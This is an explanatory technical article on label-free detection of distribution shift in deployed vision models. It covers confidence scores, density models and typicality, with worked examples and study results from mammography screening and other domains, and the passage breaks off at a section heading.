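# Detecting distribution shift in deployed vision systems without labels: confidence, density and feature distance

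## What can change after deployment, and what a monitor can see

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a photograph shows a runway. Its developers train it on images that people have already marked with the right answers, called labels, and test it on more images from the same source. Once deployed, the model receives images from other settings, such as a different camera, season or group of patients. A difference between the training data and the data received in use is called a distribution shift. A shift can lower accuracy without any visible fault, because the network returns an answer for every image, however strange. Detecting a shift without labels means using only the images and the network's response to them, before anyone can say which answers are wrong.

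Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on the X-rays of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system scores each case for suspicion of cancer and recommends recalling the woman for further examination if the score passes a fixed threshold. It recommended recall for 6.3% of women imaged on an older machine, the Hologic Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on the same maker's newer Selenia Dimensions. The team then ran the system silently alongside human readers at 12 London sites, across two screening services, in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds chosen on images from around 2016. Over roughly the first two weeks, it recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recommended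 it for 3.8% and 5.3%.

The team could not check those extra recalls against diagnoses. For the earlier, retrospective part of the study, they had waited up to 39 months to learn who developed cancer. In London they used the recall rate as a proxy and adjusted the thresholds when it was too high.

Here, "without labels" means that a monitor gets no correct answers for the images that arrive in use. It may still use labelled training data freely, for instance to compute the average feature vector of each class or to choose a threshold. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how training labels can help. The network in that study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a simple monitor caught slightly more errors when its model of normal data excluded such images.

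### From pixels to probabilities

Consider a network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, used a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, for this task. The image x enters as a grid of pixel values. Layer by layer the network condenses the grid into a feature vector, which in a ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 numbers. The final layer, the classifier head, takes weighted sums of those numbers and produces one score per class, the logits z₁ to z₄. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

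$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give probabilities of about 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. The model predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, here 0.90, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

Each of the three label-free signals comes from a different point on this path:

| Stage | What is there | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Pixel values | Density signal: how probable the image is under a separate model of the training images |
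| Feature vector | 2,048 numbers | Feature-space deviation: how far the vector lies from those of the training data |
| Logits and probabilities | 4 numbers | Confidence signal: how strongly the network favours one class |

It matters where a monitor takes its measurements because the network discards information between the pixels and the logits. A head that maps 2,048 features to four logits leaves at least 2,044 independent directions in which the feature vector can move without changing any logit. If a new scanner pushes the vector along one of those directions, its distance from the training data grows but confidence does not change. If earlier layers have already filtered out what is unusual about an image, only the pixels still contain it.

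Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a feature score measures whether an image leads to unusual features, and a logit score measures whether the network is uncertain which of its known labels to assign. Both may accompany an image from a different distribution, but neither directly measures whether the image came from one.

Similarly, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates monitoring of the input, the output and the internal representation between them, and only the input and output have established monitors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues would reserve the name "out-of-distribution monitor" for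 methods that do not examine the model's internals, because an odd feature vector can come from an odd image or from a network that has processed an ordinary image badly, and the vector alone is not enough to determine which. Most of the literature uses the name for all three signals.

### Kinds of shift

Three distributions help distinguish the kinds of shift. P(x) describes how often each kind of image appears. P(y) describes how often each correct label occurs, such as the share of women who have cancer. P(y|x) is the probability of each label given a particular image.

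In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Standard examples are a vehicle detector built on clear daytime images and then used in fog, or a model trained on daytime images and used at night. Replacing a mammography machine or changing its settings is another example. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* explains that commercial products mostly work on images the machine has already processed for the human eye, and that the noise reduction, edge enhancement and contrast adjustment can differ between systems.

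**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. For example, a model developed on equal numbers of target and non-target images may be deployed where targets are rare. The rule P(y|x) then changes too. Suppose a pattern is four times as common in diseased images as in healthy ones. A patient with the pattern has an 80% chance of disease if half of all patients are diseased, but a 31% chance if one in ten is. Some papers, including that of Roschewitz and colleagues, define label shift with P(y|x) held fixed. The two definitions are not interchangeable, since P(y|x) changes in the example above.

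**Semantic shift** occurs when the model receives kinds of object it has no label for. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a bicycle that a system must flag as an unknown concept. Bicycles had zero probability in the training P(y), and P(x) also changes because the system now receives pictures of them. Any label the model chooses for a bicycle is wrong. Usage varies for this term too, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) counts label shift as a form of semantic shift.

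Another kind of shift is concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to a software toolkit for testing image data, gives the example of an authority revising its labelling standard. No method can detect a pure concept shift without labels, because the distribution of images doesn't change and so neither does the distribution of any score computed from them.

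Among the changes that do alter the images, some are easier to detect in the model's outputs and others in feature vectors. Roschewitz and colleagues repeatedly drew batches of 250 mammography exams with an altered mix of scanners and compared each batch with reference data. Comparing the model's outputs revealed the change in 25% of batches, while comparing feature vectors revealed it in at least 80% with every encoder except one whose weights were random. The outputs were better for detecting changes in how common a disease was. This fits the path described above, since a change of scanner need not affect the quantities the head uses, whereas more disease directly changes the model's answers. However, a new scanner and a rise in disease can shift the outputs in the same way, so a jump in recalls like the one in London is not enough to identify the cause.

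Published benchmarks often don't separate these types of shift. A common test checks whether a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects, rejects scenes from another collection called Places. Wang and colleagues point out that these scenes differ from the training images in both content and style, so a good result doesn't show which difference the detector picked up. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that standard scores usually cannot distinguish the types of shift even when they detect a shift.

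Images from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and images from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers divide semantic shift further by difficulty. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes in some respect, while far-OOD images look nothing like them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, photographs of other animals are near-OOD and photographs of house numbers are far-OOD. Far cases are generally easier to detect, so a detector's high score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on near cases.

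The choice of detector also depends on which shifts the operator wants flagged. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, includes a setting in which the ideal system flags new classes but not familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. A detector tuned to score well in that setting could be a poor choice for a hospital that wants an alarm when a scanner changes.

### Unfamiliar, wrong or changed

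An operator may want to know whether an image is unfamiliar, whether a prediction is wrong, or whether the stream of images has changed. A detector that is good at detecting one of these may be poor at detecting another.

Networks often classify unfamiliar images correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. At a factor of 2, a monitor could reasonably flag every image as unfamiliar, but it would then discard about four right answers for each wrong one. There is also no obvious brightness at which the images stop being in-distribution. Errors on familiar images are more dangerous. The same team simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every image of a new class and accepts every ordinary one. It still let through more than 7% of the network's errors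 in most tests, because the network also makes mistakes on ordinary images. Failure detection is the task of ranking wrong predictions below right ones, whatever the origin of the image.

A change in the stream is a property of many images together. If a disease becomes twice as common, no single scan has to look unusual. But a few bizarre images can also disappear in the average of a large batch, which is why DataEval treats batch tests and single-image scores as complementary. Detecting a change does not show whether it does any harm.

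Other sensors can sometimes help with a related problem, checking whether the system is being used under the conditions its designers intended. In a runway detection experiment, Dario and colleagues compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the permitted approach path. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images lay inside that path, so an image could resemble the training data and still fall outside the intended conditions. Adding fog, blur or noise to the test images did not change the recorded position, so a position check could not detect those changes.

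### Scores, thresholds and two summary numbers

Each of the three signals gives one number per image, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that number triggers an alarm. The table below lists invented data for ten mammograms, five from the old scanner (ID) and five from a new one (OOD). For each image, it gives the network's confidence and the distance of the feature vector from the training data, in arbitrary units. It also shows whether the network's answer was right, which a researcher can use to evaluate the monitor but which isn't available to the monitor in deployment.

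| Image | Scanner | Answer | Confidence (MSP) | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | right | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| B | old | right | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| C | new | right | 0.95 | 5.2 |
| D | old | right | 0.93 | 2.4 |
| E | new | right | 0.90 | 4.9 |
| F | old | right | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| G | new | wrong | 0.81 | 4.1 |
| H | old | wrong | 0.74 | 1.9 |
| I | new | wrong | 0.62 | 4.4 |
| J | new | wrong | 0.55 | 4.6 |

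AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the old-scanner images are the positives. The old-scanner image has the higher confidence in 19 of the 25 pairs of old-scanner and new-scanner images, so the AUROC of confidence is 19/25, or 0.76. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 0.74, the confidence of image H. Three of the five new-scanner images (C, E and G) also pass, so FPR@95 is 60%. Feature distance has an AUROC of 1 and an FPR@95 of zero, because every old-scanner image has a smaller feature distance than every new-scanner one.

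If the target is instead wrong answers, the six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Confidence is higher for the right answer in all 24, giving an AUROC of 1. Distance is smaller for the right answer in only 13, giving an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Real signals seldom separate this neatly, but the example shows that an AUROC means little unless the reader knows what counted as positive and negative.

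The meaning of "positive" varies between papers and needs checking. OOD benchmarks commonly treat ID images as the positives, so a false positive is a missed OOD image. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) treats unsafe predictions as the positives, so a false positive is a false alarm.

Neither number reflects how rare OOD images are in practice. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images rejects the other 5% even when nothing has changed. Over the 9,266 cases in the London deployment, that would have meant about 460 false alarms.

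A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but the threshold in use may still be a poor one, and this applies to the diagnostic model as much as to its monitor. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) applied a cancer detector to images from an unfamiliar make of scanner. The detector still ranked cancers above healthy cases well, but its scores had shifted as a whole, so the old threshold no longer fitted. Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after the team realigned the scores with those from the original scanner, using no labels from the new one.

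Dang and colleagues measured how much worse monitors perform when the operator doesn't know which shift is coming. They tuned thresholds for 24 monitors against nine threats, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. The thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the threat that followed, but an operator preparing for unexpected threats has no such examples. Tuning on ID data alone, with labels for which predictions were right, worked as well as or better than tuning on a mix of other threats. The usual rule of accepting 95% of ordinary cases did worse than a tuned threshold on measures that weigh missed errors against false alarms.

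## Confidence signals: how sure the model is of its label

The standard confidence signal is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* for finding wrong answers and OOD images. The probabilities were misleading as estimates of how likely the model was to be right. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 80%, and a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise a mean confidence of 91%. But right answers on familiar images usually scored higher, so ranking images by MSP was still useful. The MSP separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.93, and digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

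### Four scores from the same logits

Here z is the logits and p is the softmax probabilities. The table lists the four common scores and their values for two invented sets of logits.

| Score | Formula | Logits (5, 1, 0) | Logits (10, 6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | 5 | 10 |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | −5.0 | −10.0 |

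A familiar image should have a high MSP and maximum logit, and a low entropy and energy.

The second set of logits is the first with 5 added to each. Softmax cancels any constant added to every logit, so the MSP and entropy are the same for both sets. Unlike the MSP, entropy also depends on how probability is spread across the classes below the top one. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. The maximum logit reflects the overall level of the logits but depends only on the top class. Energy uses all the logits, although the largest usually contributes most of the sum.

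Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed how the scores are related:

$$\log(\text{MSP}) = \text{energy} + \text{maximum logit}$$

For the first set of logits this is −5.025 + 5 = −0.025, the logarithm of 0.976. A familiar image tends to raise the maximum logit and lower the energy, and these changes largely cancel in the MSP. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six OOD collections, replacing the MSP with energy cut the average FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

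Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of training images, which would make energy a stand-in for the density of the data. However, the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change it. Familiar images tend to get higher logits, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. *CURE-OOD* (2026) gives a counterexample from networks that predict patients' survival from medical scans. These networks produced strongly negative logits for familiar scans and less negative logits for unfamiliar ones, so the energy score ranked the unfamiliar scans as more familiar under most of the shifts tested.

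The level of the logits matters more when a network has many similar classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, and a network may split the probability for a clear photograph of a dog between two breeds, which makes the MSP low even though the image is ordinary. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit for this reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, it improved on the MSP's AUROC by only 0.001. For a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of scenes from other categories, which are closer to what a deployed camera would record, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

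More recent results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet show a similar gap between easy and hard cases. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the maximum logit has an AUROC of 0.91 on iNaturalist, a far-OOD collection of nature photographs, and 0.73 on SSB-hard, a near-OOD collection.

The logits of the losing classes also contain some information that the maximum logit discards. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, combined the largest logit with several of the next largest and reported a 6.73% lower FPR@95 on ImageNet. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on a simplified mathematical model of a classifier. In that model, the order of the losing classes for OOD images is on average the reverse of their order for ID images, but variation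 in the features can hide this difference on a single image.

### Calibration, temperature and ODIN

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual fix for an overconfident model is temperature scaling. Developers divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax, and choose T using labelled images held out from training. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing the predicted class.

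Temperature scaling changes what the probabilities say about accuracy, but with two classes it cannot change which images look most confident. The MSP is then

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z_1 - z_2|/T}}$$

which rises with the gap between the two logits at any positive T. Suppose an OOD image has a gap of 4 and an ordinary image a gap of 2. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.98 and 0.88, and at T = 4 they are 0.73 and 0.62. The OOD image still comes out ahead. AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on the order of the scores, so neither improves.

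Li and colleagues produced such an ordering with a small network they trained to tell cars from trucks. The network labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no temperature can separate the two groups.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how the MSP ranks images. At T = 1, logits of (2, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.79 and logits of (2, 1, −8) give 0.73, but at T = 10 the values are 0.38 and 0.44. At very high temperatures, the MSP ranks images by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit, which can help or hurt depending on the images. No temperature recovers the overall level of the logits, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the MSP.

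ODIN, a detector from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combines a high temperature, up to 1,000, with a small change to the image. It first computes how the score S, the MSP at temperature T, responds to each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score, and runs the network again:

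$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big)$$

The score tends to rise more for ID images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between them. On crops of unfamiliar photographs, ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for one network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 38.9% to 23.4% for a network of another design.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each OOD collection before testing on the rest. They report that the choice of tuning images mattered little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later introduced a way to choose ε using only ID data.

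### Activation shaping and ensembles

Activation shaping edits the network's last steps and then computes a logit score as before. *ReAct* (2021) caps every entry of the feature vector at a fixed limit, such as the 90th percentile of entries on ID data. OOD images often produce a few abnormally large entries, and the cap stops these from inflating the logits. ASH sets the smaller entries to zero and, in some versions, rescales the rest. DICE removes the less important weights from the classifier head and leaves the feature vector unchanged.

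*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares several of these scores on networks trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet and two networks of a newer design, the transformer. The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD collections.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Swin-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Maximum logit | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
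| ReAct | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| ASH | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

ASH works when most entries of the feature vector are close to zero, as they are in a ResNet. In a transformer the entries are spread more evenly, so ASH deletes useful information, and on one of the two transformers it ranks images worse than guessing. Training also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. ReAct, ASH and DICE did best or nearly best on the network with standard training, which is probably the kind their inventors developed them on. An operator with a different network should therefore expect worse results than the published ones.

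Another approach is to ask several networks. An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network many times, each time with a random part of it switched off. The monitor averages the probabilities and takes the entropy of the average, which has two parts:

$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy of the members} + \text{disagreement between them}$$

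If two networks both output (0.5, 0.5), the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the total is again 0.69, but disagreement accounts for 0.37 of it. Researchers call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more training data could remove.

Researchers dispute whether disagreement between ensemble members is the right thing to measure. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats ensembles as natural OOD detectors because epistemic uncertainty should be highest on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that with enough training data all the members would agree, while unfamiliar images would still exist. They tested this on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a distribution over the weights of its final layer in place of separate networks.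 As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single network. Their argument is strongest for very large training sets. Ensemble members trained on a small dataset may still disagree usefully, but only about which known label to give.

### Unsure of the label, or unfamiliar with the image

All these scores assume that an unfamiliar image makes the model unsure which label to give. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) applies this idea to industrial inspection, where the model should give one class a high probability for a known fault but spread the probability more evenly over the known classes for a new kind of fault. A threshold works only if the model is also fairly sure about ordinary images.

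A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse. ImageNet has a class for each of the three objects but gives each photograph only one label, so a good model should be unsure which to choose. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with several valid labels. Five networks, including a very large one pretrained on images from the internet, were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet images. The team then tested how well logit scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet's, and the AUROC was only about 0.6.

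Krumpl and colleagues found similar results across 56 networks. The MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an average AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ID images with an average of 0.68. A monitor based on the MSP therefore tends to flag ID images that are hard to classify as OOD.

In the opposite case, the model is confident about an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on close-ups of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class. Every logit score did about as well as guessing at detecting them, and a ResNet-50 was highly confident about many of the images. Stripes may strongly favor one known label, such as zebra, over the others, even when there is no animal in the picture. A later section explains why confidence can stay high on shifted images.

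Such cases are common enough to dominate the averages. Over 14 models and three OOD collections, the MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%. These rates are far worse than the 33% that Liu and colleagues reported for energy on CIFAR-10, and they are a better guide to what to expect from a system with many classes.

Developers can try to make the assumption true by adding unrelated images to the training set and training the network to give them low confidence, a method called outlier exposure. A version by Liu and colleagues, which trains the network to give such images a high energy, reduced the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%. But developers choose which kinds of image to add, and the training may not carry over to other kinds. When Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most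 collections of new classes but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%, so a hospital that used it could get worse diagnoses after changing scanners.

### A cheap ranking of errors

Despite these failures, confidence signals are a sensible first monitor. The network already computes its logits, so the MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy take almost no extra computation, and none requires stored training data. ODIN and ensembles take more computation because they require extra runs of the network. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, logit scores were also the most consistent family across network designs.

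Confidence signals also help rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the MSP separated right from wrong answers on ID images with an average AUROC of 0.85. *VOLTA* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that many detectors that beat the MSP at finding OOD images are worse at separating right from wrong answers.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) shows both the use and the limit of such a ranking. It considers a robot that recognises what a person is doing and, depending on an uncertainty score, either acts on its prediction or falls back on a safe default. The study used three sets of recordings: EGO4D, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint; iAssist, which combines motion sensors with gaze tracking; and GTEA, which covers 20 activities. On EGO4D, the model was wrong 36.5% of the time overall, but 19.9% of the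 time on the 10% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty.

The team compared seven scores, including entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of three networks, and found that the choice made little difference. On EGO4D, their AUROCs for detecting errors ranged from 0.65 to 0.67. When the thresholds were set so that the robot acted equally often with each score, every score led to the same decision as entropy in at least about 98% of cases. The threshold and the model's accuracy mattered much more. The scores ranked errors reliably only when accuracy was above about 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist.

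The team then simulated a covariate shift by deleting half the frames of each recording. On EGO4D, the rank correlation between entropy and errors was 0.30, about the same as the 0.29 on intact recordings, so entropy remained modestly useful for identifying which predictions to distrust. The test was mild, as accuracy fell only to 60.8%. Average entropy rose from 0.803 to 0.813, so it would have been a poor way to detect the shift itself.

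Semantic shift was much harder to detect. The team withheld a random 20% of the activity classes from training and checked whether entropy was higher on them. The AUROC was 0.35 on EGO4D, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.49 on iAssist, all no better than guessing. On EGO4D the model was more confident about the activities it had never seen, with a mean MSP of 0.74 against 0.66 for the known ones. According to the team, the new activities shared movements and visual features with known ones, so the model confidently assigned them to the nearest known class. When they instead withheld the rarest activities, which they consider more distinct from the rest, the AUROC on EGO4D rose to 0.67.

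## Density signals: how probable the image is

Confidence scores only compare the labels a network already has, so an unfamiliar image can still get a high score. A density signal comes from a separate model, trained on the classifier's training images without their labels. This model estimates p(x), the probability density of an image x, and the monitor flags images with a low density. Christopher Bishop proposed this method in 1994. Low density seems the natural definition of out-of-distribution (OOD), because if p(x) is low, the training set should contain few images like x, and the classifier has had little chance to learn about them.

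The probability of a small region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume, so a density alone is not a probability. Many of the problems with density signals come from the volume.

### How a network produces a density

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. It gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values. The logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual values add up to the log density of the image:

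$$\log p(x) = \sum_d \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{d-1})$$

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, is an invertible network f that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, z. Training makes z resemble a draw from a standard Gaussian, in which every number independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of the image is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

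The first term is the Gaussian log density of z. The second is the volume term, which corrects for how much f stretches the space around x.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training images. Its exact density takes a lot of computation, but its average error over many noise levels, suitably weighted, gives a lower bound on log p(x). Detectors use this error, the diffusion loss, as a stand-in for density and treat a high loss as low density. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, also gives a lower bound.

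Researchers often call the density p(x) the likelihood and report it in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of p(x), divided by the number of pixel values in the image. Lower numbers mean a higher density.

### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

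| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN | 2.389 |
| Single-colour images | 0.589 |

Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is about 3,300 bits per image. This means the density of a house number was about 2^3,300 times that of an ordinary test photograph, and the density of a blank image was even higher.

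A PixelCNN and a VAE also ranked SVHN above CIFAR-10, and Glow models trained on photographs of faces or on ImageNet ranked SVHN above their own training data. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density than SVHN. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five Glow models barely changed it. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) later reproduced the problem with a diffusion model.

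*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow's density as an OOD detector on SVHN. Because this is far below 0.5, flagging high densities instead of low ones would work better on SVHN. But it would miss random noise completely, since the same model gave noise a lower density than practically every CIFAR-10 image.

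### Typicality in 1,000 dimensions

The same thing happens with a distribution simple enough to work out by hand. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the log density of a point depends only on its squared distance from the centre:

$$\log p(x) = -919 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$$

Each coordinate of a true sample adds 1 to the squared distance on average, for a total of about 1,000. If an OOD source produces points with half the spread, each coordinate adds only 0.25. The table gives log densities in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

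| Points | Average squared distance | Average log density | Difference from true samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True samples | 1,000 | −1,419 | 0 |
| Half the spread | 250 | −1,044 | +375 |
| The centre itself | 0 | −919 | +500 |
| Twice the spread | 4,000 | −2,919 | −1,500 |

The log density of true samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats. The samples with half the spread therefore have log densities about 17 standard deviations above the true samples' average, where a true sample would almost never fall.

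The reason is that probability depends on volume as well as density. True samples lie about 31.6 units from the centre, and the narrower ones about 15.8. The density is about 2^541 times higher at the shorter distance, but a ball of half the radius has only 2^−1,000 of the volume, so it contains hardly any of the probability.

A point is typical of a distribution if its log density is close to the average log density of the distribution's own samples. Samples with half the distribution's spread are atypical because their density is too high, and samples with twice its spread are atypical because their density is too low. A monitor that flags only low densities misses the narrower samples.

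Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use a one-dimensional version of this example to argue that the SVHN result is not a paradox. Even a perfect density model must assign high density to OOD data that fall where the training density is high. Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a test for outliers, but point out that data from another distribution need not be outliers.

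Nalisnick and colleagues found some evidence that images behave in a similar way. They analysed a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. In this model, if two collections have the same average image, the one whose pixel values vary less gets the higher density, to a rough approximation, whatever weights the network has learned. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar averages, and SVHN varies less in all three colour channels. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also raised the density of both collections by pulling pixel values towards grey.

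### Simple images, plain backgrounds and the choice of coordinates

Low variation is one form of simplicity in an image. Serrà and colleagues measured simplicity more generally by compressing images without loss and recording the file size. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log density and file size across all their image collections was below −0.9. They also averaged the pixels of random-noise images in larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the density rose steadily as the blocks grew.

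Ranking images by file size alone would have given almost the same result as using the density model. This is a problem for a monitor because a camera that drifts out of focus produces smoother images, and their density could rise while the classifier's accuracy falls.

Plain backgrounds have a similar effect. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an autoregressive model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and tested it on handwritten digits. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log density. The black background dominated the sum of log probabilities and gave the digits a high density.

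Density also depends on the units in which a file stores the image. Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A bright pixel at 0.9 then has a density of 1.8, and a dark one at 0.1 has a density of 0.2. If the file stores v = x⁴ instead, the change-of-variables rule divides each density by the slope 4x³:

$$p(v) = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}$$

The bright pixel now has a density of 0.62 and the dark one a density of 50. Their ranking has reversed, even though the pixels are the same and v determines x exactly. Storing x² instead would give every pixel the same density.

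In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that, under weak conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density the same everywhere or reverse the density ranking of chosen points, even if the density model is perfect. They argue that whether an object is anomalous shouldn't depend on how its picture is encoded, so a density threshold relies on an unstated assumption about which encoding is right. Typicality has the same weakness, because when every point has the same density, every point is typical.

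The worst cases are unlikely to arise by accident, since developers do not choose encodings to defeat their own monitors, but even standard colour encodings can lead to different densities for the same picture. Montazeran and Köthe (2025) give the example of RGB and HSV in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*.

### Three repairs and what they assume

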